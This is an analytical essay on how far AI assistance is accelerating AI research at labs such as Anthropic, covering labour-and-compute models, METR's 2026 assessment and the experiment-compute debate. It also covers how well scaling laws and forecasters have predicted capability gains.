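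## Researchers, experiments and AI assistance

Developing better methods requires people to think of ideas and write code, and compute to run experiments that show which ideas work. AI systems now do much of the coding, so understanding what new methods depend on includes asking how much AI is speeding up its own development.

### A model of labour and compute

A simple model that several later analyses borrow appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt:

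speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Software progress here means better methods rather than larger training runs. Four times the labour means every researcher does everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less.

The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by four makes progress four times as fast. Raising only one helps less, because the other becomes scarce.

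| Change | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 4 times the labour | 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 |
| 4 times the experiment compute | 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9 |
| 4 times both | 4 |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Four times the labour would then multiply the formula's output by 2.6 or 1.5. The formula may also fail if either input grows more than about 30-fold.

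Greenblatt credits about two thirds of overall progress to software and one third to training compute. Doubling the overall pace through software alone therefore requires software progress 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). With experiment compute fixed, that takes 5.3 times the labour. If experiment compute grows in proportion to labour, 2.5 times the labour is enough.

Research judgement, the ability to choose good ideas before the results are in, would appear in the formula as more progress per experiment. Suppose two labs have the same staff and compute and run the same number of experiments, but one lab's ideas work twice as often, so it progresses twice as fast. An observer who knew only the labs' speed and compute would conclude that the faster lab had 3.5 times as much labour as the other, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. To distinguish judgement from labour, the observer would also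 need to know how many experiments each lab ran and how many succeeded.

### Inventing a method and confirming it

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute the published experiments took. All the training runs in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on one machine with eight chips. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 80,000 times as many.

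Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check that the result was as good. They could still need a lot of hardware, though. ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, particularly because researchers would adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

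These results suggest that experiment compute matters less than an exponent of 0.45 implies, but the catalogue leaves out much of the compute that research uses. It covers published successes, not the failed experiments that came before them, and only some of the papers tested their ideas at large scale. It also counts every innovation equally. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes whose benefit grows with compute, so the half of the innovations that could still be developed under a compute cap might account for little of the progress.

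A lab under a tight cap could also drop such a change by mistake. DeepSeek's first trials of reinforcement learning failed on small models, and it might reasonably have given up on the method if it had been unable to try larger ones. An idea that takes little effort to invent can take a lot of compute to confirm, and a lab needs that confirmation before it commits to a large training run.

The published experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold. On that trend, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ operations in 2028, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Researchers may need more compute to find improvements, or they may use more when they have it. The catalogue doesn't show how much compute it took to invent reasoning models, since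 it excludes post-training and the private methods of closed labs.

### From more code to more research

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as they had before AI wrote most of it. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that producing eight times as much code would raise researchers' total output to 2.8 times its old level. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, then used a standard economic formula to calculate the increase as 8^0.5.

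Total output rises to between 2.7 and 2.9 times the old level, whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other work, and AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce so much code in the little time left. If it is a good substitute, they will code for most of the day, and a fivefold speed-up is enough.

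The value of the code matters more. AI may use more lines for the same job, and researchers may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after adjusting for wordiness and a smaller speed-up on important code. Kwa's central figure is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

Putting the unadjusted estimates into Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute held fixed, gives a rough timeline.

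| Quarter | Code per person | Implied labour | Implied software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Staff surveys give higher estimates. In March 2026, the median respondent at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in output. METR (2026) gives such surveys little weight because of their small samples and their framing, and because people find it hard to judge the effect. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, but their mistake is a good reason to measure progress directly.

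### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to do that inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were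 too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models affect the result, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The internal models make that reading hard to defend.

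METR then guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI adds the other 0.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. The code figures fit this timing, since they imply that AI had only a modest effect that autumn.

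Outsiders cannot check most of the case for the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence may support the conclusion better than the public charts do, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

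The finding still differs greatly from what informed people expected. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

### The missing figure for experiment compute

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute.

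The argument follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which the value of one more unit of experiment compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If AI quadruples labour, that value rises 2.1-fold. If the price of compute stays the same, the lab gains by adding more until compute has also quadrupled, which makes progress four times as fast. Because the two contributions multiply, dividing the credit by logarithms gives 55% to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to experiment compute and 20% to everything else.

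Tadepalli and METR therefore differ over how much the extra compute contributed, which depends on how strongly Anthropic responded. The table shows the effect of smaller responses when AI quadruples labour.

| Growth in experiment compute | Speed of software progress | Labour's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 times | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.6 times | 81% |
| 2-fold | 2.9 times | 71% |
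| 4-fold | 4 times | 55% |

Labour would deserve 80% of the combined credit only if Anthropic had responded to a fourfold rise in labour by increasing experiment compute just 1.5-fold or so. Tadepalli finds such a small increase implausible after a full year, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. But Tadepalli concedes that compute probably gets more expensive as a lab uses more of it, since the lab has to buy chips or take them from training and customers, which would make a smaller response sensible.

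Another difficulty is that experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, and only growth above the old trend can explain why progress sped up. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending had grown fourfold every year and experiments had always received the same share, experiment compute would have grown greatly without contributing to the acceleration. Tadepalli's explanation requires faster growth than before or a shift of compute towards experiments. The spending totals can't show whether either happened.

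Data on how Anthropic divides its compute would help test Tadepalli's step. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things labs should report, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. But the test would need a series of such figures that began well before October 2025.

In a staff interview quoted by Barlark, one researcher said that the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This gives some support to Tadepalli's claim that Anthropic had good reason to expand experiment compute. But it also suggests that compute had not grown fully in proportion to labour, because researchers should not then have felt shorter of it than before.

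The two sides may also be answering different questions. In the fourfold example, removing AI but keeping the extra compute would leave progress 1.9 times as fast as originally. If the lab bought that compute only because AI had produced more experiments to run, removing AI would remove both gains, so AI could fairly get credit for both. Keeping AI but capping experiment compute at its old level would leave progress 2.1 times as fast as originally. Tadepalli cares about this comparison because it suggests limits on experiment compute could slow AI development considerably.

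Tadepalli is right that ruling out training compute does not rule out experiment compute. But AI's share falls below half only if Anthropic increased experiment compute almost in proportion to labour, on top of its previous growth, and no published figure shows that it did. The published evidence is compatible with METR's 80% and with a much lower share.

### Whether AI can choose what to try

The less experiment compute contributed, the more AI must have sped up the researchers' own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers the case where compute did not increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If overall progress has doubled, software progress must be two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute are equally important, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up,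 or four to nine times. Further improvements also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour increase to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Faster coding alone could not produce a tenfold gain. If coding was half the job and code output is up eightfold, the other half would have to be about 12 times as productive, since (8 × 12.5)^0.5 is 10. Even if code output had doubled again since the spring, the other half would still have to be about six times as productive. Either AI now helps a great deal with deciding what to do and interpreting results, or the gain in labour is much less than tenfold and something else, such as experiment compute, made up the difference.

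Most direct measurements cover how well AI carries out research. Tom's Hardware reports results from an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is real research engineering, but a person had already chosen speed as the goal, and a timer could score every attempt. Claude also succeeded on 76% of the least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks come closer to testing judgement because the model has to work out what is wanted, though someone else still chose the task.

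Anthropic drew the same distinction in April, describing the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The interview remark about bottlenecks suggests that ideas were still scarce later in the year. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people were still leading it in late 2026.

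None of these measurements tests judgement directly. A direct test would give AI systems and experienced researchers the same list of ideas, ask each to pick which deserve compute, and then run all of them. The ideas would have to be untried, because a model may have read about the results of old ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the gap in judgement matters. John Schulman, who sees models' weaker judgement as a bottleneck, told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. On the same podcast, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, described the opposing argument. According to this argument, once an AI system is even slightly better than every human at AI research, a lab could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their numbers would outweigh every other bottleneck.

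How far trying more ideas can replace good judgement depends on how much compute each test takes. In mathematics, OpenAI could try about 4,000 problems because each attempt took little compute and Lean could check many of the answers. In AI research, testing an idea often requires a training run. Suppose an experienced researcher picks two ideas, each with a 20% chance of working, while a group of agents tries ten ideas with a 5% chance each. The researcher would average 0.4 successes and the agents 0.5, but the agents would use five times as much compute for experiments. That would be a good trade if each test took an hour on one chip, but not if each took a month on thousands of chips.

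## How far the next advances can be predicted

When a lab decides which ideas to test, it is forecasting how each will turn out. Forecasters have predicted the loss of planned models well, and the gains from more of a known method fairly well over short ranges. They have done badly at predicting which abilities appear at a given loss, and nobody has a reliable way to predict when a new method will arrive.

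### The loss of a planned model

Developers predict the loss of a large model by training small ones in the same way and extending the curve of loss against computation. Suppose the part of the loss that scaling can reduce is 1.00 after 10²⁰ operations, 0.70 after 10²¹ and 0.49 after 10²². Each tenfold increase in computation removes 30% of it, so a run of 10²⁴ operations should end at about 0.24. If the run is heading for 0.30 instead, the developer has reason to look for a bug.

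OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. That kind of forecast works because the developer knows the method and the amount of compute in advance, whereas an outsider predicting loss by date has to guess both. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and Cotra and Denain put OpenAI's rate of decline before 2026 at 0.022 a year. At that rate, the loss would have fallen to 0.83 by November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.76 by then.

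### More of a known method

Reinforcement learning had no comparable formula when reasoning models appeared. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. R climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears A.

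In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger Llama 4 model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours was still accurate at 45,000. Three repeats of one run suggested that the estimated performance ceiling could be off by about 2 percentage points either way.

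These forecasts are good, but they reach only two or three times as far as the data they were fitted to, while forecasts of pretraining loss can reach thousands of times as far. They also cover only new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose along with scores on those new problems, but the fitted curve does not predict AIME scores.

The ceiling is the hardest part to predict from early results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with the straight line against the logarithm of compute that Shen and colleagues used for chess. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly. Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Results usually flatten only late in training, after more compute than most researchers have.

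In an invented example, an S-shaped curve starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours and has a B of 2. A straight line adds 12 points with every doubling of GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 52% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 58% | 64% |
| 80,000 | 59% | 76% |

A researcher who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours could not tell from these scores which curve was right. One predicts that training is nearly finished, and the other predicts another 24 points from two more doublings.

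### A changed recipe

Khatri and colleagues' formula assumes that the model, training data and recipe stay fixed, and changing any of them can move the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, an increase that could not be predicted from the earlier runs' curve. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did training on more problems at each step. The larger Llama 4 model surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

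The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A forecaster therefore could not assume that the precision fix would add the same nine points to another recipe's ceiling.

The curves are more useful for choosing between recipes a lab already has. Some recipes look better in short runs but worse in long ones, because their performance improves quickly and then levels off at a lower level. Fitting a curve to each recipe's short runs can reveal this before the lab does the full runs. But a curve fitted to an existing recipe can't predict when someone will think of a better one.

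### Abilities at a given loss

Ivanov's formula predicts the ECI scores of open reasoning models well from their loss and release date. But Ivanov fitted it to models that already existed, and it predicts an average over many tests. It also implies that a model released two years later with the same loss should score about 14 points higher, so an ability that first appears at a loss of 0.76 this year might appear at a higher loss next year.

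Individual abilities are much harder to predict, because success on a task with many dependent steps is very sensitive to the error rate per step. On a 1,000-step argument, a model succeeds less than 1% of the time if it gets 0.5% of steps wrong, but 37% of the time if it gets 0.1% wrong. A forecaster would need to know the error rate very precisely to predict whether the next model will prove long theorems, and it can't be worked out from the loss on a sample of code.

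Even OpenAI has had difficulty predicting its own models' progress. In late 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The company knew about its unreleased models and training plans, yet its models disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss therefore seems fair, and it also applies to the people training the models.

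### The date of a new method

Forecasters can do little better at predicting when a new method will be found than to count how often methods have arrived in the past. Suppose important methods arrive at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one in the next two years is then 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, and the chance of none in four years is 14%. If the true average is one every four years, the chance of none in four years rises to 37%. Only a handful of methods since 2020 clearly qualify as important, too few to distinguish well between these rates. The count also depends on whether a method is dated from its first paper or its first success at scale, which were more than two years apart for reasoning models.

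Forecasting becomes easier once a method has worked. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* noted that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, and predicted much better results as labs increased that spending by a few orders of magnitude. Partly for the same reason, Epoch's Ege Erdil predicted that progress would speed up in 2025. He was right about the direction, but he was forecasting the effects of scaling up a method that already existed.

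### How forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

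| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
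| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A major unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd had also expected 97% in 2030, so progress came more than three years earlier than forecast. Todd's forecast that task length would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 looks about right. On mathematics, Todd gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027, and had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new results.

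Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. In the S-shaped formula behind the ECI, equal gains in capability add equal amounts to the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.7, about as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.8), while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.2. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next year will therefore forecast far too low a score.

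Forecasts over a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for programming and computer use were fairly close. Only scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, rose much more than expected, beating the forecast by 20 points. The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was already higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026, so the choice of forecasters mattered a great deal.

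Even on the right scale, log-odds, a forecast can depend heavily on its starting point. The best FrontierMath score was 2% before o3's first results and 24% after them. If the score took a year to rise from 2% to 40.7%, another nine months at the same pace in log-odds gives 91% for September 2026. Starting from 24% instead gives 55%. The higher forecast was nearly right, but a careful forecaster could have defended either at the end of 2025.

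*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within two years, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Neither their estimate nor the 70 to 90% that Todd cites is an independent check, because Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario and Todd's figure comes from the same group's blog. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

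People are also more certain about AI than they should be. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers questions about AI progress by 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. For one question, on programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

### Epoch's forecast of a slowdown

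Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast in May 2025 that once reinforcement learning reached the scale of the largest training runs, its compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. OpenAI had shown that o3, which came four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly counting only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had used about 6 × 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ in total. At tenfold growth every four months, a developer starting from R1's level would close that gap in about nine months.

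Epoch concluded that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" at that point. It also said that better data or algorithms might account for most of the progress so far, in which case improvement could continue. TechRepublic left out the "may" in its 2025 headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*.

The part about compute was probably right. Two months later, xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. There is less evidence of the predicted slowdown. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147.1 with o3 in April 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That gain of 14.7 points is close to the average of 14 a year since the first reasoning models.

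The top score rose unevenly, however, by 3.2 points from April to early October 2025 and by 11.4 over the next six and a half months. That October, Epoch's forecast might have seemed to be coming true. The error intervals on these scores are three to six points wide, so the slow period may be partly noise. Epoch's forecast covered one input, and other improvements seem to have made up for that input's slower growth.

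### The case for extending the trend

If forecasts from individual methods keep missing what comes next, it may be better to ignore the methods and extend the overall trend. Todd's 2025 forecast, that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and software around the model would all keep working until 2028, was close to this. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each method gives large gains at first and then saturates.
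2. New methods have arrived in time to replace the old ones.
3. The inputs that produce them, mainly compute and research labour, keep growing.
4. So capability will continue to rise at about the recent rate.

Progress could be steady even if each method adds less every year. Suppose each method adds 8 points in its first year, 4 in its second, 2 in its third and so on. If a new method arrives every year, the combined gain settles at about 16 points a year. If none arrives one year, the older methods still add about 8 points, half the usual gain.

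The first premise is true of fixed recipes but doubtful for whole methods. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply. Raschka had argued in 2025, before the fall, that pretraining was boring but had not reached a plateau. Benchmark scores must also level off as they approach 100%, even if the ability they measure keeps improving. This objection supports the conclusion in one way, since an old method could still produce gains. But it also means that forecasters can't reliably tell when a method is exhausted, which they would need to know to predict when a replacement is due.

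The premise that new methods arrive in time to replace old ones is weaker still. The top ECI score rose only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, while the next method was not ready. Scores then rose much faster, so the trend a forecaster sees depends on when they look. Someone who extended the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year from April 2024 would have predicted about 144 for April 2026, nearly 18 points too low. Few such replacements have happened, and people call them timely partly because they know that progress continued.

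Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But Anthropic already spends close to $40 billion a year, and three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's economy. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and human research labour to slow. AI systems that do more of the research could make up for the slower growth in labour, but they would still need compute for experiments.

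A further objection is that the benchmark trend may not track progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Internal research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so some gap in length is unsurprising. A growing gap would be more serious, because the benchmark trend could then continue while progress on real work fell further behind.

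The argument still gives a reasonable forecast for about a year ahead, because most of the relevant methods and chips already exist. A five-year forecast depends on inputs that may not be affordable and methods that nobody has found.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave the best-known version of the rival view in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He thought scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to improve the models but not transform them, because they still generalised far worse than people. He thought closing that gap would take new ideas, and that there were more companies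 than new ideas.

If this is right, extending a trend is a poor way to forecast the most important advances. Progress would slow as known methods ran out and then jump when somebody had the right idea. The arrival of o1, with its jump in the ECI and faster progress afterwards, looks somewhat like this.

One reply is that a lack of ideas did not delay reasoning models. The main ingredients were public by 2022, and more compute and researchers can supply most of what was still missing. Progress since the interview also gives little sign that known methods were reaching their limits. The ECI has stayed on its steeper trend, pretraining loss has fallen faster, and models have solved famous open problems.

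The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether Sutskever was right, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what lowered its models' loss. If the cause was mostly more compute and cleaner data, that would be evidence against his view, but a new network design, such as the looped Transformer described in press reports, may be the kind of idea he meant. His claim about generalisation is also hard to test with benchmarks, since developers can train on large numbers of similar problems. A better test would measure how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill, compared with a person.

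### Pachocki's forecast

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in his November 2026 post that he expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Outsiders may soon be able to check this forecast. He also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

The loss is the easiest part to predict. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, as it has since February, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the rate before 2026, the same drops would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years. The 2020 scaling law suggests that the remaining drop would take two to four times as much compute with no change of method, so the window looks within reach either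 way.

It is much less certain whether new abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70. Pachocki says the last group of abilities appeared at about 0.76, but he noticed that link afterwards. He gives no equation for predicting any particular ability from the loss, and "transformative" could describe almost any impressive result. Models will also improve for other reasons while the loss falls. On Ivanov's figures for open models, six months of these other improvements alone would add three or four points to the ECI.

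The clearest evidence against the forecast would be a model with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 that did little better than one at 0.73, given the same reinforcement learning and inference compute. Evidence that models with higher losses gained the same abilities at about the same time would also count against it, because the lower loss would then not have been necessary. If the loss fell only on OpenAI's code and not on other new text, the test would be uninformative. If the loss stalled above 0.70, the claim about abilities would remain untested.

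The remark about 2027 is almost impossible to refute, because "conceivably" is compatible with a year of little progress. OpenAI could make the rest of the forecast much easier to judge by listing the tasks it expects models to master in that range, with a probability for each, before it trains a model that reaches it.
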